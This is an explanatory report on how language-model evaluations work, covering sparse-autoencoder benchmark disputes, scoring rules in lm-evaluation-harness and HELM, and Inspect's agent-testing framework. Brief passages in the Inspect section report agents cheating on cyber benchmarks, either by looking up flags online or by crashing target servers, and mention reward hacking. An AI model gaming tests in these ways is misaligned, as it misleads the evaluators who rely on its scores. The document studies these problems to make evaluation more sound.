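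Those are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had looked best. The case for them now depends more on absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and on RAVEL and sparse probing. He also trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, which SAEBench had found to be a poor guide to practical performance.

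The most reliable of the other tests for ranking SAEs uses the 113 datasets from the probing study, in which SAEs did worse than logistic regression. The SAEBench team added it after publication, alongside their original probing test, which uses only five datasets. This is the clearest case in the dispute of groups building on each other's work. Kantamneni and colleagues borrowed SAEs from the SAEBench team to compare designs, the team then built a test on their datasets, and the audit showed that this test was more reliable than the original.

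### Starting again with Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models, but none of the latents carried over from the Gemma 2 dictionaries. To match latent 500 in a Gemma 2 dictionary to one in Gemma 3, researchers have to search for a counterpart, and they may not find one.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, for example, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the 1B chat model separately on four tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and ran the activations from before and after through the same unchanged SAEs. The raw activations stayed similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The latent values diverged much more, with a cosine similarity of 0.557 at layer 22 after training on a reasoning task. He then identified the latents that had switched on or off, fetched their descriptions from Neuronpedia and had a language model sort them into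 categories such as safety, code and reasoning.

The study reuses the dictionaries, the website and the labels, but it examines no latent that an earlier group had studied, so it can't confirm or correct a previous finding about one. The 2026 study of how well latent descriptions generalise across languages, described in the previous section, makes more use of other people's results because it tests the published labels.

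Chopra correctly argues that any change in the latents must come from the model because the SAE is frozen, but the size of the change depends on the SAE. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% of their length. Because of JumpReLU's thresholds, a shift of that size can turn many latents on or off even if it has no particular meaning. A random shift of equal length would show how much divergence to expect. The result held at three dictionary widths, but all three came from the same release. Gemma Scope 2's repeated seeds could show whether the same categories of latent would stand out in another dictionary.

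### The method or the dictionary?

Defenders of SAEs can argue that much of the evidence against SAEs is evidence against Gemma Scope, not against the method in general. Gemma Scope's SAEs all started from one seed, and a different run might have found a better latent for a given concept. For Gemma 2 2B, AxBench also followed common practice by applying SAEs trained on the base model to the chat model, because no SAEs trained on the chat model existed.

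This argument is partly right for steering. AxBench and both replies used Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, so they don't show what would happen with another dictionary. They do show that the result depends on the labels published with the dictionary. Groups that download a dictionary usually download its labels too, and if the labels are poor, every group that relies on them will underestimate SAEs in the same way.

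The probing result is much harder to explain away like this. Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents using labelled data, not Neuronpedia's descriptions. They repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a set of SAEs of a different type, trained by a different group. They also compared eight designs from the SAEBench team and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones. An unlucky seed could easily spoil the latent for one concept, but it is unlikely to explain an average result over 113 datasets in two model families. However, the makers of all these dictionaries trained them to reconstruct activations from a few latents, so a flaw in that objective would affect them all, and changing the seed would not fix it.

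## How do lm-evaluation-harness and HELM produce a score?

An evaluation harness is code that specifies how to word the questions, what counts as a right answer and how to average the scores. Because other groups can run the same code, a harness should prevent accidental mismatches like the one between AxBench and its first reply, which averaged the same ratings in a different order.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as a right answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "the city with the Louvre in it". The best tools for recognising that these mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. An evaluator can pay people to mark the answers, which is slow, or use another model, which also makes mistakes. Most evaluators avoid the problem by restricting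 the possible answers, usually with multiple-choice questions, so that a simple rule can mark them.

### One question through the harness

In lm-evaluation-harness, a benchmark is called a *task*, and a short configuration file usually defines it. The table shows the main lines of such a file, using a question from EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*.

| Line in the task file | What it sets | For this question |
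|---|---|---|
| `doc_to_text` | The prompt template | "Question: What is the capital of France?", then "Answer:" on a new line |
| `doc_to_choice` | The answers to compare | Berlin, Madrid, Paris, London |
| `doc_to_target` | The correct answer | The third |
| `output_type` | What to request from the model | The probability of each answer |
| `metric_list` | How to mark and combine the answers | Accuracy, averaged over questions |
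| `version` | The edition of the task | 1.0 |

The harness fills in the template for every question in the dataset. If the user wants worked examples, it puts other questions and their answers in front, usually five for MMLU. The examples come from a set reserved for them if the benchmark has one, otherwise from the training or validation questions, and as a last resort from other test questions. They help partly by showing the model what form an answer should take.

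A language model doesn't pick an option by itself. It gives a probability to every token that could come next, so the harness adds each option to the prompt in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. For an answer y made up of m tokens, following a prompt x, the calculation is

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The total is the answer's *log-likelihood*. Each term is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero, and a total closer to zero means a more probable answer. The harness compares these totals without having the model write anything, and gives it one mark if the correct option has the highest total and no marks otherwise.

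Scoring four options can take four passes through the model. If every option is a single token, as the letters A to D normally are, one pass is enough, because it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The placement of a space can affect the score, because many models have one token for "Paris" and another for "Paris" with a space before it. If a prompt ended with a space after "Answer:", the text could be split into tokens in a way that was rare in the training data. lm-evaluation-harness avoids most such problems by moving the space to the start of each answer.

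### How "Paris" can lose to Lyon

Now suppose that one of the wrong options is "the city of Lyon", and that a model produces these (invented) log-likelihoods.

| | "Paris" | "the city of Lyon" | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −4 | −8 | Paris |
| Length in bytes | 5 | 16 | |
| Log-likelihood per byte | −0.8 | −0.5 | the city of Lyon |

A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. The harness marks the model's answer right if it compares the totals and wrong if it first divides them by length.

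The raw total tends to favour short answers, because each extra token adds another negative number. (Two explanations of the harness, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* and *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024), mistakenly say that it favours long ones.) Dividing by length counters the bias towards short answers, but it can overcorrect. After "the city", the word "of" is easy to predict, and easy words like this improve a long answer's average without making the answer any more correct.

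The harness reports accuracy from raw totals as `acc` and accuracy after dividing by length as `acc_norm`. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the code divides by the number of characters instead of the number of bytes given in the description. These counts are the same for plain English but differ for accented letters and Chinese characters, which take more than one byte each.

Another option is to divide by the number of tokens, as the developers of GPT-3 did for most of their tasks. EleutherAI leaves this out because the result depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If "Paris" is one token and "the city of Lyon" is four, the averages are −4 and −2, so Lyon wins. If another model gives both answers exactly the same probabilities but splits "Paris" into three tokens, the averages are about −1.3 and −2, so Paris wins.

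The harness also offers a less common method, which subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer would have without the question. If the model gives "Paris" −9 and "the city of Lyon" −12 after a bare "Answer:", then "Paris" scores −4 − (−9) = 5 and "the city of Lyon" scores −8 − (−12) = 4. The highest score goes to the answer whose log-likelihood the question raises most, which here is "Paris".

I don't think any of these rules is the correct one in general. But the choice of rule can change which questions the model gets right, so a paper that reports "accuracy" without naming its rule is incomplete.

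### From marks to a reported score

After marking every question, the harness averages the marks. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so averaging over questions can give a different score from averaging over subjects. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right in one subject and 50% of 900 in another, its average is 53% over questions and 65% over subjects. The official MMLU code averages over questions. Biderman and colleagues say that the choice changes real MMLU results by several percentage points and that papers often don't mention it.

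The harness also reports a standard error by default. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual formula is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 3.8 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a three-point lead on HumanEval is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

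The standard error estimates only how much the score would vary with a different sample of similar questions. It doesn't include variation from rerunning a model whose output is partly random, or from rewording the prompt. Rewording the prompt can change the score by far more than the standard error, as an experiment described below shows.

The output ends with the task's version number, which lets a reader tell two editions of a task apart. According to Biderman and colleagues, naming the task and the library version has become a de facto reporting standard among the harness's users. Anyone who changes a prompt can share the edited task file, which is much more precise than describing the change in a paper.

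The maintainers still have to choose a default prompt and scoring rule for each task. They first look for a procedure that the people who train language models agree on. If there isn't one, they turn to the benchmark's official code, then to agreement among people who evaluate models, and finally to their own preference among the common versions. Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for putting developers' habits ahead of the official code. Developers are hard to influence, and many don't let outsiders run their models, so others can only match their published scores by copying their methods. Developers also tend to be the first to learn which methods suit new models. This is a sensible way to make scores comparable, but it gives the companies whose models are being tested a large say in how the testing works.

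### Scoring what the model writes

The harness can also score an answer that the model writes. The model generates text until it reaches a stopping point, such as a particular string of characters. A *filter* then extracts the answer, for example by searching for a letter after the words "The best answer is", and the harness compares it with the correct one.

EleutherAI's documentation for the next version of the harness shows the France question in four standard formats.

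| Format | Options shown in the prompt? | What the harness scores | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cloze` | No | The text of each option, such as "Paris" | Log-likelihood |
| `mcqa` | Yes, with letters | Each letter | Log-likelihood |
| `generate` | Yes, with letters | The letter in the model's reply | Generated text |
| `cot` | No | The final answer, after step-by-step reasoning | Generated text |

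Scoring generated text is closer to how people use a chatbot, but it makes the score depend on whether the model follows formatting instructions. A model that replies "Paris, obviously" to the `generate` prompt has given the right answer but may still be marked wrong, because the filter only extracts a letter. Readers need the extraction code and the model's outputs to tell how many errors were due to formatting.

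Log-likelihood scoring works better for small models and for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It can detect when a model gives the right answer a slightly higher probability than the alternatives, even if the model could not write a usable reply. This makes it a natural choice for a suite like Pythia.

The wording of the prompt affects the score even when the scoring method stays the same. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, using log-likelihoods and no worked examples. They changed only whether the prompt listed the options and whether the harness scored the options' text or their letters. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 to 3 points.

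| Model | Options not shown, text scored | Options shown, letters scored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mixtral gained almost 25 points when the options were visible, while Falcon lost 14, which widened the gap between them from 16.5 points to 55.4. When they had to answer with a letter, Falcon and GPT-NeoX did little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers read GPT-NeoX's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the format.

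GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, the same text dataset as Pythia. Biderman and colleagues imagine that the letter format had been the convention from the start. Researchers would then have seen models trained on the Pile score no better than chance, and might have blamed the dataset and wasted months trying to repair it.

### HELM's wider aim

The harness runs whichever benchmarks its user picks, so two groups can both use it and still have no test in common. Stanford HAI's *Language Models are Changing AI. We Need to Understand Them* (2022) notes that, before HELM, the original papers on Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no evaluation dataset in common. HELM's creators wanted to run every model on every test, using one procedure.

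HELM separates an evaluation into three parts. A *scenario* is a use to which someone might put a model, and it combines a task, a language and a domain (the genre of the text, who wrote it and when). *Adaptation* is the method for getting a general-purpose model to do the task. In the 2022 study this was always a prompt with a few worked examples, in simple wording that did not favour any particular model. *Metrics* are the properties to measure, and the study aimed to measure seven in each of its 16 core scenarios:

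- accuracy
- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, for example to typing errors
- fairness, for example when the text is in a different dialect
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Measuring all of these in the same scenario shows trade-offs that separate tests can miss. If one benchmark measures accuracy on exam questions and another measures toxicity on internet comments, the results don't show whether the most accurate model on a task is also the most toxic on it. HELM found that more accurate models were generally also more robust and fairer, but some models did much worse in certain scenarios when the text contained typing errors or used a different dialect. HELM used another 26 scenarios to test particular skills and risks, such as commonsense knowledge and disinformation.

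The HELM paper also classifies a larger set of possible scenarios and metrics before choosing from it, so that it can list what was left out. The first version omitted languages other than English, newer uses such as copywriting, and any measure of how people and models work together. Benchmarks don't usually publish such a list. It lets someone who sees a high overall score check whether the score covers the use they have in mind.

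Before HELM, models had been tested on 17.9% of the core scenarios, or about three of the 16, even when the team pooled results from different papers. HELM raised this to 96.0%, testing 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. The improvement was greater than the difference between the two percentages, because the older results came from different procedures. The work required more than 4,900 evaluations, $38,000 in fees for commercial models and almost 20,000 hours of processor time for open ones. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla were missing because the team had no access to them. The results also go out of date unless somebody keeps testing new models, and Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* announces that the software entered maintenance mode in June 2026.

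HELM gives every model the same prompt, but its own results showed that the best way to prompt depended on both the scenario and the model. Changing the prompting method could even alter the relationship between accuracy and calibration. HELM scores therefore compare how well models do with HELM's prompts. A model that needs different wording to do its best will look worse than it is, and no prompt is neutral enough to avoid this.

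### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that has since closed, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code published by MMLU's creators. To investigate, Hugging Face ran eight models through lm-evaluation-harness, the MMLU creators' code and HELM. All three put five worked examples before each question, but they differed at several of the steps described above.

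| Step | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| What it scores | The probabilities of A, B, C and D | The text the model generates | The probability of each letter followed by its full answer |
| When the model gets a mark | The right letter beats the other three | The model writes the right letter | The right letter and answer beat the other three |

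The original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Even if a model's most probable next word is "Zygote" (Hugging Face's example), the code marks the answer correct as long as the right letter is more probable than the other three. HELM would mark it wrong because the model would write "Zygote".

These are the scores, as percentages.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
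|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA 65B scored almost 15 points lower with the harness than with the other two implementations. Falcon 40B ranked third with those two and first with the harness, so the order of the two models depended on the implementation. The test has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is far too small to explain this.

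In Hugging Face's figures, scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, even though the original code compares probabilities and HELM reads generated text. Given five worked examples, the models apparently answered with a letter often enough that this difference mattered little. The harness differs from both in its prompt and in what it scores, so these figures alone can't show which difference caused the gap between its scores and theirs.

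The harness lowered the scores of the strongest models and raised those of the weakest. The weak models seem unable to connect each letter with the option beside it, which a model has to do to score well on letters. Scoring the full answer may let them use what they know about the subject, but for the strong models it may add irrelevant differences in length and wording.

A later experiment by Biderman and colleagues supports this. They gave five models identical MMLU prompts without worked examples and changed only whether the harness scored the letters or the text of the answers. Scoring the text lowered Mixtral's score from 67.1% to 59.7% and Mistral's from 58.6% to 48.3%, but raised GPT-NeoX's from 24.5% to 27.6% and Falcon 7B's from 25.4% to 29.1%. The changes went in the same directions as in 2023, so the choice of what to score probably caused much of the 2023 difference.

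Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the models on its leaderboard. An MMLU score from lm-evaluation-harness may therefore come from either of two quite different procedures, and if a paper doesn't give the harness version, readers have to guess from the date which one it used.

### Checking the developers' own scores

Matching the harness to the original code did not affect the scores that companies produced with private code. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang reran the whole benchmark on 25 models and compared the results with the scores developers had reported. Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra partly prompted this work. It compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0%, obtained by having the model reason before answering, with a GPT-4 score obtained with ordinary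 five-example prompts. With ordinary prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% reported for GPT-4.

Mai and Liang used all 57 subjects, with the same five examples for every model. They graded the text that models generated, because some companies' interfaces, including the one for Claude 3, did not provide token probabilities. Most of their scores were close to the developers', and the largest gap was 5.0 points. The table shows some of their scores.

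| Model | Developer's score | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5 | 77.4 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

The gaps varied with how the models were released. The eight models on the list that outsiders could use only through a company's service all scored lower on HELM than their developers had claimed, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models that anyone could download scored an average of 0.5 points higher than claimed, and Mistral 7B was the only one of them to score much lower. These gaps changed some rankings. For example, Claude 2.1 was a point ahead of Qwen1.5 72B in the developers' figures but almost four points behind it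 on HELM.

Some companies may have chosen flattering prompts, but there are other explanations for the differences between their published scores and HELM's. The published scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal versions of the models that outsiders could not test. The Claude models also received slightly different prompts from the other models in HELM. Anthropic's interface required a conversational layout, so it rejected HELM's standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 kept answering in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter.

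The Claude 3 case shows how hard it is to define equal treatment. The extra instruction meant that the models received different prompts, but without it the test would have penalised Claude 3 for its style of answering. The resulting scores are probably a better comparison of what the models know. I think Mai and Liang made the right choice, and they published every prompt and answer so that others can check. Still, the fix depended on someone noticing the problem and deciding to intervene for one family of models.

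Even within HELM, MMLU scores can cover different subjects. Another of its leaderboards, HELM Lite, tests only five (abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy), so the same model often has different MMLU scores on the two leaderboards.

### What reasoning models changed

The software behind these MMLU comparisons has since changed, so newer evidence is a better guide to how closely evaluators agree today. Log-likelihood scoring also has a more basic problem with many current models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It measures how probable "C" is immediately after "Answer:", where a reasoning model would normally write several hundred words first. The score therefore reflects what the model would answer without reasoning, which is legitimate to measure but doesn't match how people generally use these models.

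Version 0.4.12 of lm-evaluation-harness, released in May 2026, no longer lets users turn on a model's thinking mode for multiple-choice or other log-likelihood tasks (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, release notes). Earlier versions accepted this combination but failed without warning, so a user could have unknowingly published an invalid score.

Reasoning also makes generated text harder to score. A model might write "A looks plausible at first" before settling on C, and a filter that takes the first letter it finds would record A. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* says that most benchmarks expect only the final answer, so the evaluator has to remove the reasoning first. The harness has been able to do this since July 2025 if the user specifies the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Version 0.4.12 requires that marker whenever thinking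 mode is on.

Stopping strings can also cut a reasoning model off before it reaches an answer. Many tasks end the model's output at a certain string, such as a blank line, to keep a base model from inventing another question after it has answered, but the same string can easily occur in the middle of a chain of reasoning. The new release no longer passes these strings to reasoning models when they run on vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly.

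Many leading models don't provide log-likelihoods even when they answer without reasoning. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* page lists both Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's chat interface as giving no token probabilities, so the harness can score only the text those models generate. A log-likelihood score for Pythia and a generated-text score for a commercial model can therefore be no more comparable than the MMLU scores of 2023, even when both come from the same harness under the same benchmark name.

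Version 0.4.12 also corrects several ordinary mistakes in tasks. In RACE, a reading test, the prompt left out the body of the question. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a clean-up step corrupted answers that contained brackets. Everyone who used the affected versions would have got the same wrong prompts, so two groups would not have noticed the mistakes by comparing their scores. Because the code is shared, one repair reaches every user who upgrades, but it also makes older scores on those tasks unsafe to compare with new ones.

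EleutherAI has also released a preview of version 0.5, which turns the four formats in the France example into named options. A user can run ARC's easier questions as `arc_easy@cloze` and then as `arc_easy@mcqa` without editing any files, and the name shows which format produced the score. According to EleutherAI's *Migration Guide*, task files written for version 0.4 will continue to work. This should encourage researchers to report how much a score depends on the format, because switching formats is easy. It also makes it easier for a researcher to try all four and publish only the highest score, and readers could detect this only if the researcher disclosed the other three.

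## How does Inspect standardise tests of AI agents?

A test of an agent can take hundreds of steps, unlike a multiple-choice question. At each step, the model runs a command on a computer, reads the result and decides what to do next. The evaluator therefore has to provide the computer and the tools, keep the model's commands from affecting anything outside the test, and end the run if the model gets stuck. The evaluator also needs a full record of the run, because the final answer shows little about how the agent reached it.

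Groups that build their own agent tests from scratch repeat a lot of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every new cybersecurity test for agents required the same set-up code, that teams struggled to build on each other's tests, and that results were hard to reproduce. Inspect, which the institute released as open-source software in May 2024, provides shared components for both agent tests and simpler tests.

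### One task from dataset to log

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes a small "capture the flag" (CTF) test. The agent has to find a secret string of text, the flag, hidden on a Linux machine.

The test starts from a dataset, which is a list of *samples*. Each sample has an input (here, the text of a challenge) and a target (the correct flag). A sample can also list files for Inspect to copy onto the machine before the agent starts.

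A *solver* then produces an answer. For a quiz, the solver can be a single call to the model. The CTF test uses Inspect's built-in `react()` scaffold, which UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes in detail. The model receives the challenge and a list of tools, reasons about what to do, and calls a tool. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model calls the `submit()` tool with its answer. Model outputs sometimes describe a tool call without making it, so the scaffold responds to any message without a tool call with a prompt to continue or submit. In the example, the agent has up to three attempts to submit the correct flag, while the default is one.

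The tools here are `bash()`, which runs shell commands, and `python()`, which runs Python code. Both work inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the model can run code without affecting the evaluator's machine. The example uses a Docker container, which behaves much like a separate computer with its own files. Every sample gets a new sandbox, so one challenge can't interfere with another.

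When the agent submits, a *scorer* compares its answer with the target. The example's scorer, `includes()`, passes any answer that contains the flag, so an agent that submitted ten flags in one answer would pass if one of them was right. Other scorers require an exact match or use a language model to grade the answer.

The example also limits each run to 30 messages. A command usually produces two messages, the model's request and the result, so the agent can run about 14 commands after the opening messages. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers five other limits: clock time, working time (which excludes waiting, such as for a busy model provider), tokens, calls to the model, and cost. Inspect still scores a run that reaches a limit, nearly always as incorrect. A failure may mean that the agent could not find the flag, or only that it ran out of messages.

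According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, with the settings, each sample's input, output and score, and a transcript of what happened. If someone later corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason. Because the format is the same for every test, other groups can write software that reads the logs. For example, Transluce's page *Inspect* explains how to import them into Docent, a separate tool for analysing agents' transcripts.

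### What each user still chooses

Inspect fixes how the parts fit together, but users decide what most of them contain.

| Part | Fixed by Inspect | Chosen by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The fields of a sample | Which samples to run, and how many times |
| Solver | How a scaffold receives a task and returns an answer | The scaffold, its prompt and the number of attempts |
| Tools and sandbox | How tools run commands and read files in the sandbox | The tools, the container's software and its network access |
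| Scorer | How a scorer receives the answer and the target | The marking rule, and how to combine repeated runs |
| Limits | What each kind of limit counts | Which limits to set, and how high |
| Log | The format | Whether to publish it |

This makes it easy to change only the scaffold, which is a useful experiment. It also means that readers can't tell from "tested with Inspect" which scaffold and budget the testers used, and those choices can change a score substantially.

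Two heavy users of Inspect have opposite policies on scaffolds. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable scaffold and adjusts it before the real test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* names four possible scaffolds, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, chose not to tune prompts or scaffolds for each model. Their policy makes it clearer that every model had the same treatment, but it shows less of what a model can do and, as with HELM's uniform prompts, may still favour some models.

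Inspect users can give an agent internet access by accident. The default container has no network access, but UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a user's own configuration file completely replaces the default one. Docker then allows internet access unless the user blocks it.

Internet access matters because solutions to many public challenges are online, including some in Cybench, which Inspect Evals' *Cybench* describes as 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four competitions. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviewed its own Cybench transcripts, it found that GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the flag or a walkthrough online in three cases, and o3 in one. At least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating, too few to affect a score much. On CVE-Bench, an internal benchmark, the figure was at least 4.8%. Agents had crashed the target server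 instead of exploiting the security flaw the task was about. Cutting off the internet would prevent the first kind of cheating, but catching the second requires a better scorer or someone to read the transcripts.

The rule for combining repeated runs can change a score even more. Inspect Evals' version of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* follows the original in running each task ten times and counting it as solved if at least one run succeeds. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each run, its chance of passing under this rule is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Averaging the ten runs would give it a score of about 30%. Inspect averages repeated runs by default, so a user who changes the number of repeats gets the average unless they also request the original rule.

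### Why other groups adopted it

According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the institute uses Inspect for many of its tests of leading models, and more than 240 people have contributed to the code. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who submits an evaluation under the standard to build it with Inspect. This formal rule applies only to work for the institute, and other groups adopted Inspect voluntarily.

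Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the fullest account of a decision to adopt Inspect. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, already had its own framework and had run tens of thousands of samples with it. It saw four reasons not to switch. It would lose control over basic design decisions, and it already disagreed with one of them, because Inspect did not enforce strict data types as Apollo's own code did. A general tool would also be more complicated than one built for Apollo's needs, new features might take longer to arrive, and moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce bugs.

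Apollo expected Inspect to save it effort on problems that every group has, such as setting up secure sandboxes. It had found rewriting its tests in whatever framework a partner used painful, and thought that teams with a common framework could discuss and compare their methods more easily. It also wanted to support open-source tools. During a three-month trial, Apollo ran into various problems but considered none of them fundamental, and Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within hours. Apollo decided to build all its new tests in Inspect.

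Most of these benefits come from sharing and grow as more groups join. None of the reasons is that Inspect measures agents more accurately. Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", a choice that people converge on because they expect others to make it too, which describes well how a de facto standard forms.

METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 but now recommends Inspect for new projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs its own benchmark tests in Inspect. It adapted existing Inspect code for two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and wrote its own for others, including FrontierMath. Readers can browse the full logs for most of these tests. The task code Epoch publishes is identical or "extremely close" to the code it ran, so outsiders can't always rerun exactly the same test. Epoch plans to fix this by naming the exact code version behind each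 result.

Michael Schmatz of UK AISI says that CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. This second-hand account appears in a funding proposal by Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintained Inspect Evals in 2025. If it is correct, the UK and US institutes have been testing models with closely related code, though each could still choose its own scaffold and limits.

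### Porting benchmarks to Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals is a collection of existing benchmarks that contributors have *ported*, or rewritten as Inspect tasks. UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute started it in 2024. According to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*, they did so because organisations had each been writing private versions of the same benchmarks, duplicating work and getting no outside review. The collection had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 90 by September. UK AISI now reports over 200, but its online list, *Evals*, also includes tasks from a separate package called Inspect Harbor, so this total may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

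Abbas and colleagues describe how porting worked in 2025. Many contributors were volunteers in five-week groups of five to ten engineers. Each wrote a plan covering the benchmark's method and scoring, which a project manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers then wrote the code and checked each other's work in pairs. Automated tests confirmed that the basic functions worked, and someone read the logs to check that a broken tool was not causing failures.

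Contributors checked accuracy mainly by running a leading model and seeing whether its score came within 5% of the published one. Larger gaps were fairly common, often because the benchmark's creators had not published details such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Contributors were supposed to run the whole benchmark if they could, but often used a random subset that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions.

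Running only a subset of a benchmark makes this a weak check. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, the contributor runs 100 questions, and "within 5%" means five percentage points. A perfect port would fail about a quarter of the time through sampling error alone, and a port with a bug that lowered the true score to 55% would pass about half the time. Agent benchmarks are even harder to check because they have few tasks and a model may not solve any of them, so contributors had to rely on reading the logs for obvious faults.

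A mistake in the port of 3CB got through this process. Each challenge allows a certain number of turns, but the port used that number as the limit on attempts, so a challenge meant to end after ten turns would have let the agent submit ten answers. The test still ran and produced believable scores. Inspect Evals records a fix in May 2026. The same page compares GPT-4o's score of 81.8% in the port, plus or minus 11.6 points, with 73% in the original paper, and a margin that wide could hide a serious error.

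### What government users reported in 2025

In September 2025 Arcadia asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently, producing a wrong score with no sign of an error. The causes included badly configured tools and undetected *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. Updates to software that the evaluations depended on could also change their behaviour without anyone noticing. Users did not fully trust the implementations, so they checked them before use, and different teams repeated the same checks.

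Arcadia published this in a funding proposal, so it had a reason to emphasise unsolved problems, and eight replies can't show how common the faults were. But it was also describing defects in its own product, and the proposal includes endorsements from several UK AISI staff, one of whom valued running many benchmarks on consistent infrastructure. The criticism and praise are compatible, because a shared port saves each team from writing the code, but teams using it for high-stakes tests still have to check whether it works.

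For a time the maintainers responded by asking for more evidence. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required each new submission to include an analysis of the transcripts and a report on whether the test's name, data and scoring matched what it claimed to measure. The project no longer accepts code for new evaluations, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and add a register entry that points to one exact version.

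Two groups that follow the same entry therefore get the same task code, but entries get less scrutiny than ports did. Automated checks confirm that the task exists, looks runnable and matches its description, but authors no longer have to follow the old rules on validity and scoring. The maintainers plan to show how well each entry follows those rules, but until they do, users again have to judge for themselves whether a newly listed test works. In *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), UK AISI asks users to report faults in the existing ports by uploading logs, in Inspect's shared format, that show the problem.

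### METR changes its software and its tasks

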